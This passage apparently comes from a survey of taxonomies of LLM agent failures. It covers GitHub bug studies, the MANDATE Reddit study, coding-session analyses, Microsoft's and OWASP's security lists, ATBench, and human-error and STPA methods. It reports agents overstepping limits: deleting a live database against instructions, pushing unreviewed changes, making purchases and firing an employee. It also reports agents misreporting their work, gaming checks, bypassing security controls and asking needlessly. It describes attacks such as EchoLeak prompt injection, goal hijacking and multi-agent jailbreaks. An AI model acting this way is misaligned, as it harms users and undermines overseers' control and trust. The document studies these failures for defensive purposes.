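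This combination of stage and capability covers 771 of the 1,189 GitHub records with complete labels. External conditions caused 61% of these failures and agents caused 39%, so a developer who treated every failed call as the model's mistake would usually look for the cause in the wrong place. Li and colleagues inspected 50 of these records and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 failures had external causes, and developers had fixed all ten outside the agent. The agent had caused the other seven, and developers had fixed four of those in the agent and three through configuration, the framework or documentation.

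### Research papers and GitHub compared

The two sources give very different pictures of how agents fail.

| Label | Research papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Type: external API/tool failure | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| Type: tool misuse | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Type: planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Type: misinterpreted perception | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Stage: carrying out the work | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| Capability: acting | 17.4% | 65.5% |
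| Capability: reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Capability: self-regulation | 12.6% | 11.6% |

Only eight GitHub records are planning failures. Li and colleagues caution that the percentages measure how visible a failure is in each source, not how often it occurs, so the low count doesn't show that deployed agents plan well. A developer gets an error message when a service is down, but to find a bad plan, someone has to read the trace and work out what a better one would have been.

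The search method probably adds to the difference. The GitHub search used words such as "bug", "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", many of which describe visible software symptoms. The share of failures in the execution stage ranged from 51% to 89%, depending on which group of search phrases found the records.

The gap between the sources for the execution stage, about 47 percentage points, stayed between 43 and 47 points when the researchers dropped the ten largest repositories or weighted the repositories differently. It also remained when they kept only the 22 papers that tested language-model agents empirically. These checks can't separate differences in reporting from differences in how often agents fail.

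The researchers then froze the taxonomy and applied it to 12 later papers. All but one of the 69 failures in those papers fitted an existing type; the exception was "context collapse". Since this check used only papers, it doesn't show whether the types also cover newer failures reported on GitHub.

### Which bugs enter a collection

Some studies use only reports of faults that developers later fixed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 closed issues and accepted code changes in 40 projects. Well over half of the sample came from frameworks, the general toolkits that developers use to build agents.

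The resulting 34 fault types fall into four groups. The largest group, infrastructure and reliability, has 155 faults, including 72 from incompatible or missing software packages and 8 from incorrect documentation. Another 86 faults fall under "agent reasoning and control", which also includes faults outside a model's reasoning, such as a wrong file path in a model's configuration. TRAIL would class that fault as a system error.

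Shah and colleagues also recorded symptoms, of which only 6.8% were "agent behaviour anomalies", such as repeating steps, leaving an assigned role or losing the conversation. MAST mainly describes these failures.

The selection rules help explain the low share. Shah and colleagues discarded feature requests, users' mistakes and reports that nobody could reproduce. Agents often fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next, so the rule against irreproducible reports probably removed some real misbehaviour. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) similarly kept only issues with confirmed fixes. It also excluded reports containing several bugs, which Li and colleagues would have split into separate episodes.

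A confirmed fix is good evidence of what caused a fault. But when a model misreads an instruction, there may be no faulty line of code to change, so the bug report is less likely to lead to a fix.

Shah and colleagues also asked 145 developers to assess the taxonomy, and 83.8% said that it covered the faults they had encountered. They suggested additions including semantic failures (errors of meaning rather than form) and failures of coordination between agents, both of which are common in taxonomies based on traces.

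### MANDATE and its Reddit posts

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that users described themselves. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of which discuss coding agents or models that people run on their own computers.

The researchers first drew up categories from 120 posts that described failures. They then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for failures that fitted none of these, which added six categories. Finally, GPT-5.1 classified the whole collection and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the collection. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model's labels were usually right, but it missed about a third of the failures, so the true total is probably higher.

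The taxonomy, MANDATE, has 23 failure types in seven groups, whose initials form its name. The percentages are shares of all instances.

| Group | Share | Failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or a source (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Goes beyond the task (7.5%), acts without asking (4.2%), bypasses a security control (1.3%), asks needlessly (1.2%), leaves its role (0.8%), delegates more than the user authorised (0.6%) |
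| (Social) norm violation | 6.8% | Is overconfident (3.6%), gives in to a mistaken user (1.4%), flatters or over-apologises (1.3%), overrates its own work (0.5%) |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes a check without achieving the purpose |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction (13.0%), departs from the expected procedure (11.5%), makes an unsuitable plan (1.8%), fails to adapt to changes (0.5%) |
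| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), wastes time or money (9.1%), stops too early (4.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Discloses confidential information |

Cost matters much more in bug reports and user complaints than in taxonomies of correctness. MAST deliberately leaves out inefficiency, but a user who pays for each request notices when an agent unpacks the same few hundred archives after every small change. This kind of waste accounts for 603 instances.

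### When the task succeeds and the agent still fails

MANDATE's central case is an agent that does what the user asked in a way the user didn't expect or want. In a scenario that the researchers composed from real posts, a user asks an agent for two small changes to a program. The agent makes them, saves them to the project's history, and uploads them to the shared copy before the user has reviewed them. The changes may be correct, but the user has to undo the upload. MANDATE labels this "under-escalation", which means taking a consequential step without asking.

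Mittal and colleagues judge an agent's behaviour separately from the outcome. A run can contain a failure even if the task succeeded, and a poor result isn't a failure unless the agent's behaviour caused it. The taxonomy excludes cases where the model wasn't good enough to solve the problem, so it would leave out much of what SWE-agent's scheme calls "incorrect implementation".

Most trace-based schemes miss the failure in which the agent uploaded changes that the user expected to review first. Their annotators usually read only failed runs, and this run passed. Even if they did read it, the trace would show the request and the upload but not the user's expectation. MAST's mode for disobeying the task covers only stated requirements. Some written expectations also go untested, such as the *τ-bench* rule about confirming returns.

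*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the distinction between a good result and acceptable conduct. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks and rated each one on five-point scales. The task in which the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor had the lowest rating for trust (3.10) and the highest for wanting to approve actions beforehand (4.65). Students objected when the agent acted without a preview, even when they rated the output as successful. The researchers call this "delegation regret".

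The students reacted less strongly when the agent checked an assignment before submission, although a mistake there could have harmed them more. They could verify that result themselves, but nobody could unsend the email. However, only one of the five tasks involved contacting another person, so the study can't show how far the finding extends to other actions.

### Complaints compared with experience

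Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to find types of failure, then surveyed 73 experienced users to learn how many had encountered each type. Each participant read about five types, with an example of each, and 14 to 17 participants assessed each type.

The Reddit and survey rankings had almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Flattery and needless apology made up 1.3% of the Reddit instances, but 13 of 16 participants had experienced them. Giving in to a mistaken user made up 1.4%, and 15 of 17 participants had experienced it. Exposure of information was more common on Reddit, at 2.5%, but only 1 of 14 participants had experienced it.

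People also forget failures. Before seeing the examples, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Their answers covered only 14 of the 23 types, and nobody mentioned flattery. Complaints therefore depend on how often a failure happens and on whether users notice it, remember it and think it worth reporting.

On average, participants expected the failure types they rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice. Reddit complaints and the survey probably both underrepresent such failures, since people can report only the failures they know about.

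### Real sessions and public incidents

Traces that include users' reactions can show where an agent did not meet their expectations. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. They counted a failure only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 such episodes. An episode could have several labels.

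The most common failure, at 38.3%, was violating a constraint the developer had stated. Misreading what the developer wanted accounted for 27.0%, inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work for 22.6%, and faulty code for 17.8%. Malformed commands and tool calls made up only 2.9%. Developers rarely need to object to malformed calls, because the agent can often correct them after an error message.

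Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract the episodes, and a second pass rejected nearly half of its 29,896 candidates. Some of those rejected described behaviour that GPT-5.4 had classed as bad although the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. The final collection leaves out cases where developers discarded the agent's work or repaired it themselves without complaining.

Public incident databases contain failures that were serious or unusual enough for someone to publicise. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two such databases and defines "agent" broadly enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot. Its 12 failure modes describe what a person could know, see, stop or undo. One, "no effective repair", applies when nobody can reverse the harm or put it right. This category is of little use in benchmarks because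 testers can reset a simulated shop after each run.

The databases overrepresent severe harm, consumer products and incidents covered by the English-language press. They also omit details that would help explain a failure, such as how many actions the agent took after the last human input and whether it had to ask for approval. In one incident, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues point out that the same agent would have returned a list if it had only been able to report what it found.

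## Industry lists of security and safety failures

Security teams have to prepare for failures that no incident database contains yet, including some that occur only when an attacker causes them. Through threat modelling, they work out from an agent's design how each of its abilities, such as storing memories or messaging other agents, could fail or be exploited by someone else. They can list a failure if it has a plausible scenario, even if no trace shows it occurring.

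In the shirt exchange, an annotator would mark the missing argument, the repeated call and the false price note. A security reviewer would care most that the worker can complete an exchange that nobody can undo, and would record this weakness even if the run had gone well. The reviewer would then estimate how much harm it could do and look for a defence. Security lists therefore describe a failure's possible effects and the controls against it, rather than the step where it began or its share of failed runs.

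### Microsoft's taxonomy of April 2025

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues. The taxonomy divides 27 failure modes into security and safety failures, and into novel and existing ones. Security failures compromise a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures affect the responsible use of AI and typically harm users or society. Novel modes occur only in agents, while existing modes also occur in other AI systems but pose a greater risk in agents.

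- Novel security failures (6). An attacker takes over an agent (*agent compromise*), adds a malicious one (*agent injection*), passes one off as a trusted agent (*agent impersonation*), tampers with the way the system creates agents (*agent provisioning poisoning*), alters the sequence of work (*agent flow manipulation*) or defeats safeguards through the exchanges between agents (*multi-agent jailbreaks*).
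- Novel safety failures (4). Harmful content in messages between agents reaches a user (*intra-agent responsible AI issues*). An agent that serves several people favours some of them (*harms of allocation*). Staff lose the knowledge needed for work that they have handed over (*organizational knowledge loss*). An agent puts its objective before people's safety (*prioritization leading to user safety issues*).
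- Existing security failures (10). Three concern corrupted information: *memory poisoning and theft*, *targeted knowledge base poisoning* and *cross-domain prompt injection*, in which an agent obeys instructions contained in outside material. The others are *human-in-the-loop bypass*, *function compromise*, *incorrect permissions*, *resource exhaustion*, *insufficient isolation*, *excessive agency* and *loss of data provenance*, which means losing track of where data came from.
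- Existing safety failures (7). These are *insufficient transparency and accountability*, *parasocial relationships* (unhealthy attachments to an agent), *bias amplification*, *user impersonation* (an agent passing for a person), *insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent*, *hallucinations* and *misinterpretation of instructions*.

Microsoft says the list draws on failures its red team had found in the company's own agents, reviews by internal research, security and product groups, and interviews with outside agent developers. The company used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how a system could fail and with what consequences, and applied it to both existing and planned systems. Bryan and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive and that not every mode applies to every agent.

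Bryan and colleagues' division between security and safety does not match the division between attacks and accidents. They classify excessive agency as a security failure, but their example involves no attacker: a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. When another agent deletes a database's existing entries to make room for new ones, they classify this as a safety failure, although it damages the integrity of the data. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* calls the whole catalogue adversarial, which fits the novel security modes but not most of the 11 safety modes.

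Each entry has a description and a sample scenario. Entries for novel modes also list possible effects, but these lists don't help much in setting priorities because all six novel security modes have the same six effects, including user harm and denial of service.

The defences are more useful than the failure modes for organising work, because one defence often covers several modes. For example, giving every agent its own identity helps against impersonation, excessive permissions and unclear accountability.

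The taxonomy has few labels for ordinary mistakes in carrying out a task. "Misinterpretation of instructions" might cover the planner leaving out the price condition in the shirt exchange, and "hallucinations" might cover the false price note. No label covers the call with a missing argument or the repeat of that call without changes. Bryan and colleagues left out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models unless the agent setting adds something new.

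### The revision of June 2026

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second version of the taxonomy in June 2026. It describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and the second as based on twelve months of red-team tests against deployed agents. The second version adds seven failure modes.

| Added mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A component from an outside supplier changes how the agent behaves |
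| Goal hijacking | An attacker redirects the agent's goal without fully taking over the agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent gains extra permissions because another accepts its claims about itself |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Material on the screen misleads an agent that operates a graphical interface |
| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session distorts the agent's later reasoning |
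| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the standards that connect agents to tools |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals details of its tools, instructions or safeguards |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used of those standards. Microsoft attributes the update partly to MCP's growth, noting that researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. It also cites the spread of open-source agents such as OpenClaw, in which an audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and the arrival of commercial agents that operate graphical interfaces. The first version had no separate category for failures of such agents.

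Red teaming also changed Microsoft's view of which failure modes matter. Its testers exploited failures of human approval most consistently. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on capability disclosure, which in a chatbot would mostly be embarrassing. Session contamination was hard to detect because no single step looked wrong and most systems could not analyse a whole session.

Microsoft reported these findings in words such as "high frequency". The announcement doesn't give the number of tests or systems, or how often each failure occurred. Microsoft says that the tests disproved some of the original predictions but doesn't name them. Exact counts would measure how often skilled testers succeeded with the methods they chose, not how often a failure happens in normal use. They would still let readers compare the failure modes and use later tests to see whether a defence had worked.

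Microsoft presents the taxonomy as a tool for threat modelling, not a compliance checklist. Developers should go through the modes and decide whether each could occur in their system and whether any control would detect or prevent it. They can do this without knowing how often each failure occurs, but they need that information to decide which control to build first.

### OWASP's ten entries

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its short lists of the most serious software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed over more than a year, and a board that included members from the US standards agency NIST and the Alan Turing Institute reviewed the list.

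*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-line rule for applying each entry to real events. The table shortens these rules and adds the closest modes in Microsoft's two versions, based on the published definitions.

| OWASP entry | Evidence required by Kumar and colleagues | Closest Microsoft modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's content redirects the agent | Goal hijacking (2026), cross-domain prompt injection |
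| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions | Excessive agency |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Somebody abuses credentials, identity or delegated authority | Incorrect permissions, inter-agent trust escalation (2026) |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is hostile or compromised | Function compromise, supply chain compromise (2026) |
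| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should not have been able to | Insufficient isolation |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information affects later behaviour | Memory poisoning, session context contamination (2026) |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Somebody forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents | Agent impersonation, agent flow manipulation |
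| 8. Cascading failures | A fault spreads beyond its origin | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and acts on it | Hallucinations, insufficient intelligibility for consent |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended role | Agent compromise, excessive agency |

The OWASP and Microsoft lists overlap mostly on security. OWASP has no entry for parasocial relationships, lost organisational knowledge or unequal treatment of users. It does list cascading failures, which Microsoft covers only indirectly, for instance when one agent passes a bias on to others.

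Four of Microsoft's seven additions closely match entries that OWASP had published six months earlier. The match isn't independent confirmation, though, because Bryan and another contributor to Microsoft's taxonomy sat on OWASP's review board (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*), and Microsoft's first version cites OWASP's earlier work on threats to agents.

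Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the project, write that the entries "are not theoretical risks" and name an example for six of the ten. Their example for goal hijacking is EchoLeak, in which researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant disclose data. Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The example for rogue agents is more serious: in July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. An annotator using MAST would probably label this "disobey task specification", a name that doesn't suggest the agent had any intent.

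### ATBench's three axes

Security lists often mix categories based on the origin of a failure, the agent's behaviour and the resulting damage. "Memory poisoning" names an origin, "excessive agency" a behaviour and "organizational knowledge loss" a consequence. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts these on three separate axes and gives each unsafe run one label on every axis.

| Axis | Categories |
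|---|---|
| Risk source (8) | Malicious user instruction, direct or indirect prompt injection, unreliable information, misleading tool description, malicious tool, corrupted tool feedback, the agent's own failure |
| Failure mode (14) | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action, flawed planning, four kinds of improper tool use, insecure execution, departure from procedure, waste, five kinds of harmful output |
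| Real-world harm (10) | Privacy, financial, security, physical, psychological, reputational, societal, public services, fairness, lost function or opportunity |

An agent might delete a customer's records without asking, either because of a malicious document or because it misread the request. Microsoft's taxonomy would put these cases under different failure modes, cross-domain prompt injection and misinterpretation of instructions. In ATBench, they can share a failure mode (unconfirmed action) and a harm, and differ only in risk source. Requiring confirmation would help in both cases, but a filter for malicious documents would help only in the first.

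The scheme can also describe accidents. In the shirt exchange, the source is the agent's own failure and the harm is financial. The failure mode is less obvious, because the agent's departure from procedure, its failure to validate a result and the false information it gave the customer all fit. ATBench's annotators must choose the behaviour most central to the chain of causes. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system for detecting unsafe runs, already had the failure-mode and harm axes, and *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) adapts all three axes to two agents in real use.

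ATBench contains 1,000 runs, 497 of them unsafe. A language model generated the runs to fit chosen combinations of labels, and five reviewers checked every run. They changed the safe or unsafe verdict in only 5 cases but corrected 165 of the finer labels.

The test measures whether a model can diagnose a finished run. GPT-5.4 correctly classified 73.7% of the runs as safe or unsafe. On the unsafe runs, it identified the right risk source in 33.6% of cases, the right harm in 30.2% and the right failure mode in only 13.5%. Human annotators also found failure modes the hardest to label. GPT-5.4 recognised 73.8% of malicious user instructions but almost none of the cases where the tool was malicious. A developer who used such a model to sort unsafe runs would often try to fix the wrong thing.

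ATBench shows that annotators can apply a security team's categories to traces. Its label counts don't measure how common each failure is, because the benchmark's designers chose the mix. Measuring how often failures occur would require recordings of deployed agents.

### The dispute over lists without frequencies

Wang and colleagues criticise categories derived from threat models because they describe what a system might do, not which breakdowns recur in use. A top-ten list is especially open to this criticism because limiting a list to ten risks implies that the eleventh matters less, whereas Microsoft's taxonomy doesn't rank its modes. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which examines a related OWASP list, warns that experts' votes can reflect their recent reading and the previous year's list.

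Industry lists have good reason to include failures that nobody has seen in traces, because samples of ordinary runs often miss rare but severe ones. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, a random sample of 1,642 runs, the size of MAST's larger collection, has only about a 15% chance of including it. An agent that completes 100,000 runs a day would still fail this way about ten times a day. Attacks are even harder to observe, because a benchmark without an attacker won't contain them, however large the sample. These sampling limits don't justify calling a particular entry severe or ranking it above another.

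OWASP combined an expert vote with incident data to rank the entries in its separate list for applications built on language models, which it updated in August 2026. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, so that one unusual year of data couldn't override the vote.

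The two sources disagreed about the top entry, prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams defending against it so heavily that few successful attacks become public. This is plausible, but the same argument could justify any entry with a low incident count unless somebody also measures how often attacks occur and how many the defences stop.

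Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, collected 487 public records and matched 451 of them to OWASP's agentic list. Each matched record received 2.14 entries on average, and the researchers warn against reading the totals as frequencies. Incident counts also depend on who publishes the records. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but this share rises to 40% without the ten websites that contributed the most records.

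The registry does show which kinds of failure exist. Of its 184 records with real harm, 87 involved no attacker, although the total includes 43 cases with physical machines that don't use generative AI. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found a similar pattern in a catalogue of 199 incidents. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. More use and more reporting probably explain part of the increase, but a list that focuses mainly on attackers would miss much of the harm.

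Nobody can verify that a list of possible failures is complete. If researchers have traces of agent runs, they can at least freeze the categories and check whether new runs fit them. Kumar and colleagues matched every software agent in their registry to an OWASP entry, but they had designed the matching rules to leave none unassigned, and they don't treat the full coverage as validation. Broad entries also make matches easier to find. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticizes OWASP's lists for lacking detail about how attacks appear and for being hard to turn into controls.

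*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) compared 16 security frameworks with a list of 193 threats. Guidance from OWASP's agentic project ranked highest, covering 65.3% of the threats at least moderately but giving specific defences for only 14.5%. These figures measure coverage of that list, which may have gaps.

A more modest check is to compare a set of tests with known incidents, as Kumar and colleagues did for InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Its 1,054 cases covered only 3 of the registry's 12 types of system, and every case involved an attacker. A team that relied on it alone would not have tested for failures like the deletion at Replit.

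## Human error and safety engineering classifications applied to agents

Psychologists and safety engineers had classified failures for decades before language-model agents existed, and some researchers now apply their schemes to these agents. The psychologists' categories depend on what a person intended, which is hard to establish for an agent, while the engineers' methods mostly examine what a system did or could do.

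### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, give the example of someone who planned to lock a door without putting the chain on, but put it on anyway while thinking that this wasn't the plan. Norman explained slips through schemas, which are stored patterns of action. Several can be active at once, so the wrong one may take over.

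The psychologist James Reason extended this work in his 1990 book *Human Error*. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) and *OntoPret* (2025) summarise his categories:

- A *slip* is a wrong action in support of a correct plan, such as typing the wrong number.
- A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting a step.
- A *mistake* is a wrong plan, however well the person carries it out.
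- A *violation* is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure.

Reason's scheme also uses three levels of behaviour from the engineer Jens Rasmussen, which the teaching notes *Types of Error* describe. Skill-based behaviour is well practised and almost automatic. In rule-based behaviour, people apply a stored rule to a situation they recognise, and in knowledge-based behaviour they work out what to do from general knowledge. Slips and lapses occur at the skill-based level, and mistakes at the other two. The levels assume that people have learned through practice. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) notes that someone without much expertise won't have the developed set of rules that the scheme needs. An agent's trace doesn't show which actions are "automatic".

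Some agent taxonomies draw a similar line between plan and execution. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) used GPT-4o to separate failures of approach, where the agent chose the wrong plan, from failures of execution, where the approach was sound but the implementation was flawed. Execution failures include logic errors in code, which Norman would not call slips because an agent that writes faulty logic probably wrote the code it meant to write. The "action mismatch" category of Bi and colleagues is closer to his definition because it applies when a tool call does not match the purpose the agent has just stated.

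*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent errors into 88 fine categories in 10 families. One fine category covers actions that differ from the agent's intent. Two language models labelling the same errors agreed reasonably well on the family (Cohen's kappa of 0.66) but less well on the fine category (0.30), so the researchers draw no conclusions from single fine categories.

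The planner's omission of the price condition in the shirt exchange is hard to classify because the category depends on the planner's intention, and the message would look the same whichever category applied. The omission was a lapse if the planner forgot the condition, a slip if it meant to include it, a mistake if it judged the condition unimportant, and a violation if it knew it had to pass the condition on and chose not to.

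The agent's written reasoning might settle the question, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, caution that it doesn't always match the reasoning that produced the action. They also cite evidence that models may learn to hide bad behaviour if developers penalise them for reasoning about it.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tests how far stated reasoning explains decisions in poker. The agent had to estimate its inputs, restate a decision rule and choose an action. In 33.4% of the errors by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the inputs were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one case the rule required a raise because 0.42 was well above the threshold of 0.217, but the agent overrode it, citing "marginal strength".

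These errors look like slips because the action contradicts the stated rule, but nearly all of them went in the same direction. If the model had just been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred about equally in both directions. The researchers suspect that it was hedging, which is closer to a mistake. Such decisions made up only 8.4% of another model's errors.

### HFACS and the analysis of agent incidents

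Reason also distinguished active failures, the errors of the people directly involved, from latent failures, the weaknesses already present in the organisation. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turned this model into a coding scheme for accidents. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Weigmann, 2000) reported that human error played a part in 70 to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents. Most reporting systems, however, were not based on a theory of human error, which made it hard to identify what to change.

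HFACS looks for causes at four levels:

1. unsafe acts, such as skill-based errors;
2. preconditions for unsafe acts, such as environmental factors;
3. unsafe supervision, such as a supervisor planning an inappropriate operation;
4. organisational influences, such as the organisation's processes.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) adapts the scheme to all of the department's occupations.

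Recent work that combines HFACS with language models mostly applies it to people. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to assign codes from the first two HFACS levels to accident reports. Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026), in *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*, also automate the coding of human accidents. Both papers use a model to annotate accidents and do not study the model's own failures.

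The second level fits agents worst. A chapter on *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* lists fatigue, fear, heat and noise among the stressors that make error more likely, and none of them affects an agent. However, Rahman and colleagues found agents that deleted files late in long runs, when their input was filling up or they needed to free resources. These deletions resemble errors people make under pressure, but rest wouldn't prevent them. The developer would have to change what the harness keeps in the input or give the agent more disk space.

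Training doesn't transfer neatly either, because an airline can retrain one pilot, while retraining a model changes every agent that uses it. The top two levels fit better, because people still decide which permissions an agent gets and who reviews its work.

Ezell and colleagues keep the chain of causes but replace the levels with three categories. *System factors* are the agent's training data and feedback, its training method, the developer's standing instructions and the harness, all of which are the same wherever the agent is used. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular case. *Cognitive errors* are the faults in the agent's behaviour that come closest to the incident in the chain. They illustrate the four types of cognitive error with an agent that adds the payment service Stripe to a web application.

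| Function | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent doesn't notice or attend to an input | It overlooks existing code and plans to duplicate it |
| Understanding | It doesn't grasp what the input means for the task | It doesn't realise that a subscription requires recurring bills |
| Decision-making | It chooses badly among possible actions | It builds its own card form instead of using Stripe's safer one |
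| Action execution | It carries out the action improperly | It leaves out error handling |

The labels describe observable behaviour and, according to Ezell and colleagues, don't imply a human-like mind. Some of the causes listed under them, such as "forgets or gets distracted from goal(s)", still concern intentions and attention.

The categories can overlap. A badly specified training reward is a system factor, but it is also a contextual factor because it encodes the task's goal. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to choose whichever category points to a useful correction.

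They apply the framework to EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The system factor was a harness that neither filtered the malicious input nor blocked the harmful output, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is uncertain. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. In Reason's taxonomy, only the second would be a violation. To determine which happened, investigators would need logs, the model's written reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences, which Microsoft has not published.

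The paper includes only one full case, EchoLeak, so it doesn't show whether separate investigators would choose the same factors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls AI incident analysis in general "nascent".

### Unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, classifies actions by whether they are unsafe in context, so the analyst doesn't need to know what the agent intended. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the main steps. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then model who or what controls each part of the system and identify the unsafe control actions in that model. Finally, they work out the scenarios that could cause those actions.

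According to *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a complete entry names the source, the type, the control action, the context and the related hazard. The table below applies the four standard types to the online shop.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The planner doesn't pass on the price condition when it assigns the exchange |
| Provided | The worker exchanges the shirt when the new one costs more than the customer agreed to pay |
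| Too early or too late | The worker makes the exchange before the customer has confirmed it |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The worker keeps a shirt reserved after the customer has cancelled |

The second row applies to the original run whether the worker misread the price or recorded it wrongly. Analysts return to the cause of the error only in the last step, where they can list several possible causes without deciding which one occurred.

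*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. In the example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason for the appointment in its email to colleagues. Every tool works correctly, and no attacker is involved.

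The researchers began with the people affected and what they value, such as privacy, and treated the opposite of each value as a possible loss. They derived two requirements from these losses: emails must contain only essential details, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change. They then turned the requirements into rules for tool calls. An email must not include data private to anyone but its recipient, and each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. Software outside the agent would block forbidden calls, require necessary ones, allow safe ones and ask the user about the rest.

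Doshi and colleagues checked the design in Alloy, a language for formal models. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With them, it found no violations among the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify people. The check covered a model of the system, not a working agent, and it depends on private data being labelled correctly, so an unlabelled diagnosis could still pass through.

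STPA can also cover the people and software around a model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to a safety-analysis tool built on a language model. The controllers include the model, the layer that validates its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include unlogged model calls and reports sent out with unresolved validation errors. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies a longer checklist to a system that calls APIs. The checklist covers whether each control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

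The lists grow quickly. A system with only 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Like Microsoft's threat modelling, the method does not estimate how often each one occurs.

### Scoring two agent failures

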